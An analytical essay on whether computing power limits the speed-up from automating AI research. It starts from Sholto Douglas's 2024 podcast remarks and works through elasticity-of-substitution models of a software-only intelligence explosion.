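# Sholto Douglas on compute as the bottleneck in automated AI research

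## What Douglas and Bricken said in March 2024

AI systems can do some of the work of AI researchers, so AI could speed up its own development. People disagree about how much. Those who expect only a small speed-up from automating researchers often argue that AI progress is limited by computing power, not by the number of researchers. They usually cite Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher who discussed the question in a March 2024 interview. Douglas did say that compute was a limit, but he did not say that automating researchers would help only a little, and in the same answer he said something close to the opposite.

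Douglas and Bricken spoke on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in an episode of more than three hours titled *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think*. Douglas worked at the time on Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Patel introduced him by citing another researcher, Noam Brown, who had said that Douglas had spent only a year and a half in the field and was already one of the people who mattered most to Gemini's success. Bricken worked at the AI company Anthropic on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find out what goes on inside a trained model. Douglas told Patel that he had worked mainly on inference, the running of finished models, with some work on pre-training, the first and largest stage of making a new one. He was close to the research on new models, but it was not his full-time job.

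An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research, the research produces better AI systems, and those do the next round of research faster. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes a runaway loop that ends in extremely fast progress. In the software-only version, the stock of chips stays fixed and all the gains come from software progress, meaning better algorithms, data and training methods. Whether such a loop could run depends on what research needs. It needs research labour, which is the thinking, coding and analysis that people or AI systems do. It also needs experiment compute, the computing power labs use to test ideas rather than to do final training runs or serve users. Finally, it needs what researchers call taste, the skill of judging from incomplete evidence which ideas deserve a test.

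### A thousand copies of Sholto

About half an hour into the conversation, Patel said the existing models of an intelligence explosion came from economists. If automated AI researchers would cause the explosion, he said, one might as well ask AI researchers whether it is plausible. So he asked Douglas and Bricken what would happen "if I have a thousand agent Sholtos or agent Trentons".

Douglas said that "one of the important bounding constraints here is compute", but also that you could "dramatically speed up AI research". He expected that within a couple of years AI would do many of his daily software engineering tasks, which would speed up his work and with it the rate of progress. Most labs were "somewhat compute bound", he said, because there are always more experiments to run, and he compared this with biology, where scientists have to grow cells before they can learn anything from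 them. He called the limit "at least a short term planning constraint", then said that much more compute was coming, as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was trying to raise $7 trillion for chips and everyone else was buying more too.

Bricken was thinking about the engineering. Claude, Anthropic's model, could then write only small modules of his team's code, and he wanted models that were more reliable and could take in far more text at once. Still, he found it plausible that AI would automate most of his tasks within a few years. When Patel asked whether that would cause an intelligence explosion, Bricken answered, "No, in a way that accelerates research", and added that the effects compound because the faster he does his engineering, the more experiments he can run.

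Patel then brought up the cost of training. Making an AI much smarter requires training a new model, not just having the AI rewrite a few lines of its own code, and each generation costs far more than the last. Douglas agreed that this would slow progress but didn't estimate by how much. He said the field should try very hard to measure how much of a software engineer's job AI can do.

Douglas said the hard part of his work was choosing among ideas on thin evidence, not writing code. Patel still wanted to know where the bottleneck was, and asked whether AI would simply make the best researchers faster. If it were that simple, Douglas replied, "why can't we scale our current research teams better?" He said labs had not managed to make use of the hundreds or thousands of capable people available. He then said that teams like his were at the moment held back less by engineering work than by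 "compute to run and get signal" and by taste in picking the right thing to do. The popular claim comes from this passage.

Bricken cut in to add, "For the Gemini team." His own team wanted to keep hiring talented engineers, and he called the shortage of them a big bottleneck. This difference may arise because people who design new models have to train models to test an idea, whereas interpretability researchers can often study an existing model.

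Douglas conceded the point at once, saying "Obviously more people are better," but he could not see how to organise them. Google had something like 180,000 or 200,000 employees, and he had thought a lot about how Gemini might draw on all those software engineers. His difficulty with organising people makes his puzzle weaker evidence about compute. A team may fail to absorb a thousand newcomers because it has no chips for their experiments, or because a thousand people take a lot of managing. AI copies might need much less managing, and Douglas suggested a few minutes later that AIs could become easier to bring up to speed than other people.

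Patel asked Douglas how much more effective he would be with ten times the chips for his experiments. Douglas answered for the whole programme, which he guessed would go "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute or something like that". Patel called this an elasticity of 0.5, but it is closer to 0.7, meaning that one per cent more compute would speed up progress by about 0.7 per cent. Douglas's estimate was an offhand guess about one team, and Patel did not ask how much ten times more researchers would help.

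In the following ten minutes, Douglas distinguished two ways in which AI could speed up AI research. The first was by helping people find better algorithms, for which he thought more compute was "a necessary component", even with an assistant that made coding several times faster. The second was by producing training material for the next model, provided that someone could check the reasoning in it. Later in those ten minutes, Patel suggested that advanced AI would take more and more researchers finding small improvements that add up, rather than one sudden discovery. "That feels like the correct story to me", said Douglas. Bricken added, "Especially while we're still hardware constrained."

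### Where the paraphrase departs from the transcript

Douglas said that compute limits AI research, that it limited Gemini more than engineering work did, and that ten times more compute would make a large difference. Citing him for these claims is accurate if the citation includes his qualifier "at the moment".

The paraphrase "more researchers yield little" depends on premises that Douglas did not supply. One is that automated researchers would bring only engineering skill. But Douglas named taste alongside compute, and a thousand good copies of him would have his taste and might improve on it. Another is that extra labour cannot get more out of the same chips, when Douglas's own job was largely to make models run faster. Patel pointed out during the interview that Carl Shulman, an earlier guest, counted that kind of work as part of an intelligence explosion. The limit would also last only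 if the supply of chips stayed roughly fixed, and Douglas expected it to grow a great deal.

Douglas contradicted the conclusion itself. He said that AI could speed up research dramatically, that more people are better, and that progress comes from ever more researchers. There may be a good case that he was wrong and that his remark about compute implies less acceleration than he expected, but he did not make that argument.

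Only Douglas described compute as the bottleneck. Bricken agreed that hardware was scarce, but said that engineers were scarce on his own team too, and that more engineering meant more experiments.

### Inference Magazine's version

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, an essay from January 2025, restated the remark more firmly. The essay predicts that AI will add 3 to 9 per cent a year to economic growth in the near future, which is fast by historical standards but not explosive, partly because automating AI research will not help much at first. Public material on the subject was scarce, and Inference Magazine acknowledged that most of its analysis of research automation rested on this one interview. It quoted the five-for-ten guess twice, and told readers that the most important thing to understand is that labs are "constrained by computational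 power to run experiments, not by researchers".

Douglas said that engineering mattered less than compute and taste. The essay replaces his comparison with an unqualified "not" and refers to researchers in general instead of engineering work.

Inference Magazine itself argued that because experiment clusters cost billions of dollars and researchers cost far less, a lab with idle chips should hire people until the chips are busy. Automated researchers also need chips to run on. The essay's very rough guess was that a lab spends about 60 per cent of its compute on serving customers and only about 10 per cent on experiments. If automated researchers take their chips from that 10 per cent, and their ideas are no better than those of the best humans, the lab should run no copies at all. This conclusion depends on the AI needing a lot of compute, and on the lab taking the chips from experiments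 when it could take them from serving customers. Inference Magazine also accepted that an AI with better research intuition than the best people would change this conclusion. Its doubts were about the weaker systems that would come first, which would be quick at coding but have poorer ideas.

Douglas had guessed at the effect of ten times more compute. In the comments, a reader asked what he would have said about ten times more intellectual labour at his own level, which Patel had not asked. Inference Magazine replied that ten times as many people running experiments would each get a tenth of the compute, but conceded that a lab could then choose from better ideas, fix bugs before starting a run, and tune its code for each new design. It expected "some returns to adding more intellectual labour", which would diminish as the thinking used chips needed for experiments. This reply is closer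 to what Douglas said than the essay is. Another reader doubted that compute was the bottleneck, arguing that OpenAI seemed to be spending about as much on salaries as on experiment compute, and that it led Google with less hardware, which could mean that its researchers were better.

### What Douglas has said since

By May 2025 Douglas had moved to Anthropic, where he worked on reinforcement learning (RL), which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. He and Bricken returned to Patel's podcast for *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, which has a chapter called "Inference compute will bottleneck AGI" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly what people can). The chapter is about how many AI workers the world's chips could run, which is a different subject from the 2024 claim that its title resembles.

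Patel started from about 10 million chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 in 2025 and 100 million in 2028. Douglas thought people underrated the limit on compute. He said the world might get "tens of millions of geniuses in a data center", but it would not instantly double its population. In a rough calculation, he said an H100 might produce 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second. Patel had seen a paper that put human thought at ten, so one chip would match a hundred people. At that rate, 100 million chips would match ten billion people, more than the world's population, and Douglas did not reconcile this with his earlier remark. He still thought it "highly likely we get dramatically inference bottlenecked in 2027 and 2028", after which chipmakers would, with some lag, make as many chips as they could.

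A limit on how many copies of a model can run caps how much research labour AI can supply, while a limit on experiments caps how much a given amount of that labour can find out. A lab might have models that need so little compute that it could run millions of them, and still lack the chips to test their ideas. It might also have spare chips for tests, but models that need too much compute to run in large numbers. The two limits are related because thinking and testing use the same hardware, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

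In the next chapter, Douglas was more hopeful about labour than he had been a year before. Noam Shazeer, a leading designer of model architectures, says that about 5 per cent of his ideas work, and he succeeds by trying a great many. Douglas argued that AI without Shazeer's intuition could still transform research if it could fully implement his ideas, since "Noam Shazeer at 100x speed" would be "kind of wild". Patel objected that Shazeer would not have the compute to try them all. Douglas had made the same point in 2024, but Bricken changed the subject before Douglas could respond. Douglas also said that models could learn research intuition by practice, because in machine learning researchers can clearly measure whether a model's error went down. Bricken still wanted more people. His team had grown sixfold since he joined, and he had five projects ready for a fellowship programme but was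 mentoring one.

According to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic's Sholto Douglas on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), Douglas said in February 2026 that chips were the near-term constraint, this time on the growth of the whole industry. He had stopped writing code himself, though he had still written 10 per cent of his lines with the previous Claude model. He was now slowed by having to switch between several copies of Claude to guide them. He also talked of a "software-only singularity", meaning a period in which AI outpaces people at digital work while physical work, such as laboratory biology, lags behind. He did not mean progress on a fixed stock of chips.

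Douglas said on Joe Lonsdale's podcast in August 2026 that models now do a day or two of work on their own, like a junior member of the team, and that several were doing reinforcement-learning research while he talked. His remarks appear in an edited translation on the Chinese site Huxiu, *Anthropic核心技术负责人称蒸馏会毁掉前沿研发，中美AI竞赛不会单边暂停* (虎嗅网, 2026). They bear out his 2024 forecast about engineering tasks. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) draws on an investigation of Anthropic by the evaluation group METR to assess how much faster research is going as a result. She concludes that the company appears to have crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is capability progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to the work.

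## Why AI research needs compute, and how far judgement can replace it

AI researchers usually cannot tell from theory whether an idea will make a model better, so they have to train a model with the idea in it and see what happens. Labs therefore need chips as well as clever researchers, though researchers who choose their tests well need fewer chips. Much of the disagreement about automated research is about how far good judgement can reduce the number of chips needed.

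### One round of research

Douglas described his work to Patel as a cycle that starts with a long list of ideas, such as a new way to arrange a model's layers. Listing them takes no compute, although some come from faults that appeared only in earlier large runs. The researchers pick a few ideas and train small models with and without each change, at several sizes. Then they plot each model's error against the compute used to train it. The points often lie along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, and the researchers extend it to guess how the change would perform in a model far too expensive to train as a test.

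Many changes fail at this stage, and Douglas thought most people would be surprised by how much of the work goes into understanding why. A bad idea, a bug and a poorly chosen setting can all produce the same disappointing curve, and telling them apart may take more runs. The changes that pass go into a large training run.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a companion to the AI 2027 scenario, sketches how a lab might divide its chips in a typical month. Most go to one big training run. Several teams split the rest, and each does about one small training run a week, with tiny runs in between to catch bugs. Spending figures suggest that experiments take a larger share. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the final run took only a small part of the research compute budget at three AI companies, including the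 Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and models that the companies never released. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, press reports also indicate that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments. Inference Magazine had guessed that experiments take about 10 per cent of a typical lab's compute. If the true share is much larger, running automated researchers would use up a smaller fraction of the compute available for experiments.

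### When small tests mislead

Douglas warned that changes which help a small model can hurt a large one. The gains from a new optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's internal numbers (its parameters) during training, can shrink as models grow. Developers had claimed that their new optimizers trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned eleven optimizers with equal care and compared them at four model sizes. The best were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Much of the claimed advantage came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Changing a single setting in a popular training recipe made AdamW itself twice as fast, so a lab that left that setting alone could measure a twofold gain from a new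 optimizer that was no better than AdamW.

An advantage can also disappear in larger models. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov and colleagues (2025) found that one family of optimizers could beat AdamW on small models when each training step used a lot of data, but not on a model with 720 million parameters. The two teams disagreed about which optimizers were best, which Wen and colleagues attributed mainly to differences in batch size and tuning.

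Small tests can also make a good idea look weaker than it is. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design, using tiny models with fewer than 30 million parameters. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the size of training runs in 2017, they estimated a gap of about 77 times. Most of the later refinements they tested each cut compute by less than a factor of two, and the saving did not grow with size.

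Mistakes of this kind have affected whole generations of models. In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan at OpenAI concluded from scaling laws that, as compute grew, labs should increase model size much faster than the amount of training data. Labs that followed this advice trained large models on too little data. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the two recipes perform about equally well at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested, and differ only at larger sizes.

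Patel asked why labs did not shift more of their chips to experiments if compute was the bottleneck. Douglas answered that a lab which kept refining small models might drift towards methods that don't work at scale, without noticing. Large models also behave in ways that small ones don't, and researchers have to see this behaviour before they can work on it. A lab therefore has to keep doing big runs and near-frontier experiments (tests that are a substantial fraction of the size of the largest current training runs). Good judgement can probably reduce this part of a lab's compute use the least.

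### How judgement stretches compute

Careful work can make small tests much more informative. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with as few as 4 million parameters, each in less than an hour on one chip. Models this small are very sensitive to their training settings. The team could see no scaling law when it tried four combinations of settings at each size, but it got an accurate one with 256. Such a search takes patience but few chips, since a single run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. The team then tested where in a transformer to put its normalisation layers, which keep the model's internal numbers in a stable range. The field had taken nearly three years to settle this, and the team reached the same answer using only as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs.

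Lourie and colleagues could predict results reliably for models up to roughly ten times larger, but beyond that their curves spread widely. Under one reasonable assumption, the losing design would have overtaken the winner at some larger size. Their method also works only while the training data stays the same, so it can't be used for a large part of AI research. They concluded that small experiments still need judgement.

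In June 2024, three months after the podcast, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI could supply the judgement. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he imagined automated researchers increasing a leading lab's research labour about a millionfold. He agreed with Douglas that compute would be a bottleneck, probably the most important one, so he did not expect research to go a million times faster. But he found it hard to believe that so much extra labour could not make the same chips at least ten times as useful, so he expected research to go about ten times as fast.

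Aschenbrenner's colleagues at AI labs told him that most projects could use 3 to 10 times less compute if researchers avoided silly bugs, got things right first time and ran only the most informative experiments. An intern at one lab kept proposing experiments to a senior researcher, who turned them down because the results were predictable. Aschenbrenner thought an AI that had studied every past experiment could screen proposals far better. He also pointed out that the original transformer took only eight chips and a few days to train. The figures from Gundlach and colleagues support him, since even their tiny tests would have shown the transformer well ahead, though they would have understated its lead.

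Denain and Wu noted that experiments get less out of each chip than final training runs do, because failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs waste compute. Estimates of how much AI could recover vary. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that AI with superhuman coding skill, but without better taste, would speed research up only 1.2 to 2 times by wasting less compute. They included the savings from stopping experiments as soon as the answer is clear. Stopping early is risky, though, because Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse late in training, so a researcher may discard the better one.

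Aschenbrenner's friend James Bradbury raised an objection that resembles Douglas's puzzle about Google's engineers. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet they contribute little to the most advanced models, which Bradbury attributed to their lack of compute. Aschenbrenner replied that far fewer of them are strong researchers, that most had not been working on language models, and that they don't know what the labs know. He added that Google DeepMind was rumoured to have much more experiment compute than OpenAI but did not seem to be far ahead. Neither comparison settles much, because academics lack both chips and inside knowledge, and Google and OpenAI differ in many ways besides their hardware.

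### What researchers guessed

To estimate how much the speed of research depends on researchers' skill, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends between November 2024 and March 2025, all current or former staff of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked them to compare two versions of their company, one where everyone was as good as the best person there and one where everyone was as good as the median. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast in the first version, while Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected 4 times. Better choice and interpretation of experiments alone accounted for a factor of 3.25.

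Tom Davidson cited the survey, rounding the result to six, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He used it to argue that compute limits constrain smarter researchers less than additional researchers. That seems right up to a point, because the survey question changed the staff while keeping the chips the same. But a real company already employs some top researchers, so Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that raising everyone to that level would bring only about a 2.5-fold gain. The survey is also not strong evidence, because it asked only eight friends about a hypothetical company.

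Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports another set of interviews, held in March 2024, the same month as the podcast. Five current or former researchers at leading AI companies imagined that each employee was replaced by 30 digital copies with the same skills, thinking 30 times as fast, which would give the company 900 times as much research labour. Compute for research would keep growing at its usual rate, and the copies would run on extra chips. The table converts the researchers' answers into multiples of the normal pace. Its last three columns cover only the experimental part of a project.

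| Researcher | Overall AI progress | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5–3× | 1.3× | 1.15× | 1.05× |
| 2 | about 3× | 1.5–2× | less than for no bugs | more than for no bugs |
| 3 | 20× | 2–5× | 2–4× | 10× |
| 4 | 2.5–10× | 2–5× | 2–5× | "massively" faster |
| 5 | 3–10× | 1.05× | 1.1–1.15× | 1.15–1.2× |

Most of them said the main bottleneck was the time it takes to run experiments. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. Another pointed to real-world data, which robotics needs and thinking alone can't produce. They disagreed about how well people choose experiments now. One thought competent researchers already chose about as well as possible, while another thought a few experiments are worth far more than the rest and that the copies might find more of them.

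They also disagreed about small experiments. Coding time usually limits these, so fast AI coders could run many more, but some methods work only in large models. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might do nothing for GPT-2.

The individual numbers are hard to reconcile. The savings researcher 5 listed multiply to about 1.5, far below their overall estimate. Forethought recruited all five researchers through its authors' contacts, and thought they best represented researchers who expect fairly fast progress. Even so, all five estimated speedups well above zero, including those who thought compute would be an obstacle.

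### From Douglas's guess to a formula

Douglas's guess that ten times the compute would give five times the progress implies an output elasticity of about 0.7. An output elasticity measures the effect of one input while the others stay fixed. If progress is proportional to compute raised to the power *a*, then 10^*a* = 5, so *a* = log 5 / log 10, or about 0.70. With Patel's 0.5, ten times the compute would give only about 3.2 times the progress.

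To say anything about labour, one needs an assumption about how the two inputs combine. The simplest one that economists use is the Cobb-Douglas form:

progress = compute^*a* × labour^(1−*a*)

With *a* = 0.70, labour has an exponent of 0.30. Since 10^0.30 is about 2, each tenfold rise in labour doubles the speed of progress, and a thousandfold rise makes it about eight times as fast. The 900-fold rise in the Forethought interviews gives a speedup of 7.7 times, which is within the range of the interviewees' answers. People cite the guess of 0.70 against fast progress, but Aschenbrenner, one of the best-known believers in fast progress, argued for only a tenfold speedup, and his millionfold rise in labour gives 64 times in this formula.

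This is only an illustration, because the 0.70 rests on an offhand guess and other guesses are very different. Kokotajlo and Lifland report an informal Twitter poll in which 185 people estimated how much faster their research would go with ten times the compute. The median answer was between 1.2 and 2 times, though the respondents probably do less compute-heavy work than Gemini's researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that researchers at the leading labs would work at 40 per cent of their current speed with a tenth of the compute, which implies an exponent of about 0.4. With that exponent, a thousandfold rise in labour would give about 63 times the progress.

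The calculation also treats all of Gemini's compute as experiment compute. Since Douglas was talking about the whole programme, he may have been thinking partly of bigger training runs. If so, the exponent for experiments alone is lower than 0.70.

Finally, the formula assumes constant returns to scale, so twice the labour and twice the compute give twice the progress. This is reasonable for researchers who think faster, because if people and chips all ran 30 times as fast, the same research would take a thirtieth of the time. It is less reasonable for extra researchers, who can duplicate each other's work. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that making researchers 30 times faster would speed research up 7 times, and that also having 30 times as many researchers would speed it up by a further factor of only 3.

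### Two different elasticities

Even if Douglas's guess were exactly right, it would give only the output elasticity of compute. It would not show how well labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements and the scarce one limits output; when it is above 1, they are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. The Cobb-Douglas form assumes that σ is exactly 1, and nothing Douglas said supports that choice over another.

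The table uses a more general formula, which allows other values of σ and still has constant returns. The weights in each row are set so that the formula reproduces Douglas's guess.

| σ | 10× compute | 10× labour | 1,000× labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5× | 1.4× | 1.7× |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 5× | 2× | 8× |
| 1.25 | 5× | 2.5× | 36× |

If Patel had also asked about ten times the labour, the answer would have helped only a little in choosing between the rows. An offhand guess could easily be 1.4, 2 or 2.5. For a thousandfold rise in labour, 1.4 would imply a speedup of less than two, 2 would imply eight, and 2.5 would imply 36.

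## Whether fixed compute would stop a software-only intelligence explosion

Sceptics about a software-only intelligence explosion accept that choosing experiments well reduces the number of chips a lab needs, but think there is a limit to these savings. They argue that once a lab designs every experiment as well as it can, adding automated researchers won't produce results any faster on the same chips. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so each improvement takes more experiments than the last. On this view, progress would speed up for a while after automation and then slow down. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* rejects the software-only explosion mainly because of limits on experiment compute and real-world data.

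The argument from compute works only if compute and research labour are complements, with σ below 1.

### Where the ceiling comes from

Economists call the general formula that allows for different values of σ the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form. Applied to AI research, it is:

speed = [α × compute^ρ + (1 − α) × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Compute, labour and speed are multiples of today's levels, so each equals 1 today. The weight α is the output elasticity of compute at today's mix of inputs. The exponent ρ is another way of writing σ, and is negative for complements and positive for substitutes. As ρ approaches zero, the formula approaches the Cobb-Douglas form.

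Suppose compute stays at 1 while labour grows. If ρ is −0.2, the term labour^ρ falls from 1 to 0.63 when labour grows tenfold, and to 0.25 when it grows a thousandfold. As labour grows without limit, the term approaches zero and the speed of research approaches α^(1/ρ). If compute and labour have equal weights (α = 0.5), this limit is 32 times today's speed, no matter how many AI researchers are added or how capable they are.

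Nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research, so Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* used the economists Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American factories. Epoch AI concluded that with a σ this low, an explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient. In an April 2025 reply for Forethought, Tom Davidson wasn't sure how Epoch AI had reached that figure. In his reconstruction, ρ is about −0.4 and the weights are equal, which puts the ceiling at about 6. He had heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, and at −0.15 the ceiling is 102.

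Epoch AI also noted that, among several kinds of software, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each by a factor of around 3 to 4 a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but Epoch AI acknowledged that it doesn't show how far labour could replace them. Epoch AI also argued that better programming tools had not sharply accelerated science, though the recent acceleration at Anthropic has weakened this argument. Epoch AI called its evidence low in quality and did not rule out a σ of 1 or more, but thought people should treat a software-only explosion as unlikely by default.

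### How much the weight on compute matters

Davidson gave compute and labour equal weights, but Douglas's guess implies that compute counts for more. Neither of them put that guess into the CES formula. To do so, one chooses α so that ten times the compute gives five times the progress:

α = (1 − 5^ρ) / (1 − 10^ρ)

This gives an α of 0.79 when ρ is −0.4, and 0.75 when ρ is −0.2. Both exceed the simpler calculation's 0.70, because with complements each further addition of compute helps less, so the effect has to start out larger. The ceilings fall to 1.8 and 4.3, respectively.

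The next table compares these ceilings with Davidson's. Its last column uses Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work at 40 per cent of their current speed.

| ρ | σ | Ceiling, equal weights | Ceiling, Douglas's guess | Ceiling, Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6× | 1.8× | 22× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32× | 4.3× | 210× |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102× | 8× | 960× |

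Most of the debate is about ρ, but for a given ρ, the maximum speedup can differ more than tenfold depending on whose offhand guess is used for the weight. Douglas's guess strongly favours the sceptics, because with his weight research could go only about eight times as fast, even under the economists' least restrictive estimate of ρ.

The lowest ceiling, 1.8, is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess that a company would do research about 2.5 times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best ones. Under that ceiling, even superintelligent researchers couldn't speed up research that much. If their guess is right, labour must replace compute more easily in AI research than it replaces machines in a factory.

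### Davidson's replies

Davidson objects that factory studies are a poor guide to AI research. They usually cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two, while an explosion would multiply labour by thousands or more. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster-thinking. Over longer periods the whole economy behaves as if σ were close to 1, perhaps because firms invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Fast-thinking AIs might make such changes to a lab within days.

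These are good reasons to distrust the figure of 0.7, but they don't show how high the true figure is. A sceptic can agree that smarter researchers would get more out of each chip and still think there is a limit to how much anyone can get. Finding new ways of working may also take experiments.

Davidson finds the ceilings implausibly low. He thinks that if trillions of superintelligent researchers joined a lab today, progress would surely become more than 10 times as fast, and probably more than 30 times. They could optimise every part of the system, invent much better algorithms and waste less compute. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, but that range depends on his equal weights. With Douglas's weight, a ceiling of 10 requires a ρ of about −0.14, and a ceiling of 30 requires one closer to zero. Davidson accepts that a sceptic could simply say the ceiling is low.

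His next reply is that a lab needs experiments, and chips are only a means of running them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the lab can run twice as many experiments on the same chips with models of the same ability. Both inputs then grow during an explosion, even though the hardware stays fixed. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* had warned that software progress elsewhere might not greatly reduce the compute each experiment needs. For example, an improvement that reduces the compute needed to run a finished model may not reduce the compute needed to train one.

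Sceptics can also argue that only near-frontier experiments matter. If better algorithms make a lab's experiments more powerful, they make its largest training runs more powerful by the same factor, so each experiment remains just as small relative to the frontier. A lab could avoid this for a time by holding its best model at a fixed level of ability and training it with less and less compute. It would then have more compute for experiments and could run its AI researchers on less, but it would eventually have to resume training more capable models to get an intelligence explosion.

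Davidson answers that near-frontier experiments have been getting scarcer for ten years, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. If these experiments were the bottleneck, he argues, software progress should have slowed down, but it hasn't.

This is less convincing than it sounds. The number of such tests the world could run may have fallen while each leading lab could still run about as many as before, because the labs' budgets grew along with their models. More researchers also joined the field, which may have hidden a slowdown. It is also unclear whether progress was steady. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that the data give only an average rate of software progress, and that the evidence for a constant rate is weak.

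Davidson's last reply, and roughly the one he considers most important, is that only one route to better AI has to avoid the bottleneck. Labs might learn enough from small experiments, improve scaffolding (the software that lets a finished model use tools and work through long tasks), or have models produce training data for their successors. In the CES formula, the weakest link limits research, but a lab can drop a route that stalls and put its effort into another.

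This is a strong argument if the routes really are alternatives. But producing training data also takes a lot of compute, and scaffolding can't improve a model indefinitely. Small experiments may also miss some gains. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, some advances show their full value only at large scale, though the transformer stood out even in tiny tests. The argument depends on a route that keeps working as software becomes thousands of times more efficient, and nobody has shown that one exists.

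Davidson gave a 10 to 40 per cent chance that an explosion would happen despite compute bottlenecks, and did not claim to have refuted the sceptics. He defined an explosion as at least 100,000-fold growth in effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, in under a year and without any new hardware. At recent rates, with compute and software each growing 3 to 4 times a year, that much growth would take four or five years. He expected any bottleneck to matter mostly in the later stages, because a ρ of −0.2 and a ρ of zero give similar results until labour has grown enormously. However, the results begin to differ sooner than this suggests. With equal weights on labour and compute, a thousandfold rise in labour makes research 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if ρ is zero.

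In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden later estimated about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year, and only about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. These estimates are broadly in line with Davidson's earlier range.

### An estimate from four labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to measure σ inside AI companies. In their model, the rate at which algorithms improve depends on the combined input of compute and labour, which follows the CES formula with γ as the weight on compute. It also depends on a penalty λ, at most 1, for researchers who duplicate each other's work, and on a number φ, which is below 1 if proportional improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better. They assumed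 that AI could fully replace human researchers and that hardware stayed fixed. The condition for an explosion then depends on σ.

| σ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| below 1 | φ > 1 |
| exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

The condition in the top row is very hard to meet. If φ were above 1, ideas would get easier to find so quickly that a fixed team of humans could set off an explosion without AI doing any of the research. Whitfill and Wu thought this fairly implausible, so in their model a σ below 1 more or less rules out an explosion. A σ above 1 makes one possible, but only if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly.

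To estimate σ, they assumed that labs choose the cheapest mix of researchers and chips for the research they want to do. When computing gets cheaper relative to salaries, a lab uses more of it per employee, and σ measures how strongly the lab responds. They collected figures on staff, wages, compute and chip prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

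With raw compute as the input, the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers (σ) was 2.58. If the two were complements, the large fall in the price of computing should have reduced compute's share of the labs' spending. Its share grew instead, which suggests that they are substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run, measured as its research compute divided by its training compute. Chips had become cheaper, but training runs had grown so much that the price of such an experiment had risen faster than wages. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as one would expect if labour couldn't replace them. The new estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the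 number of near-frontier experiments also rises.

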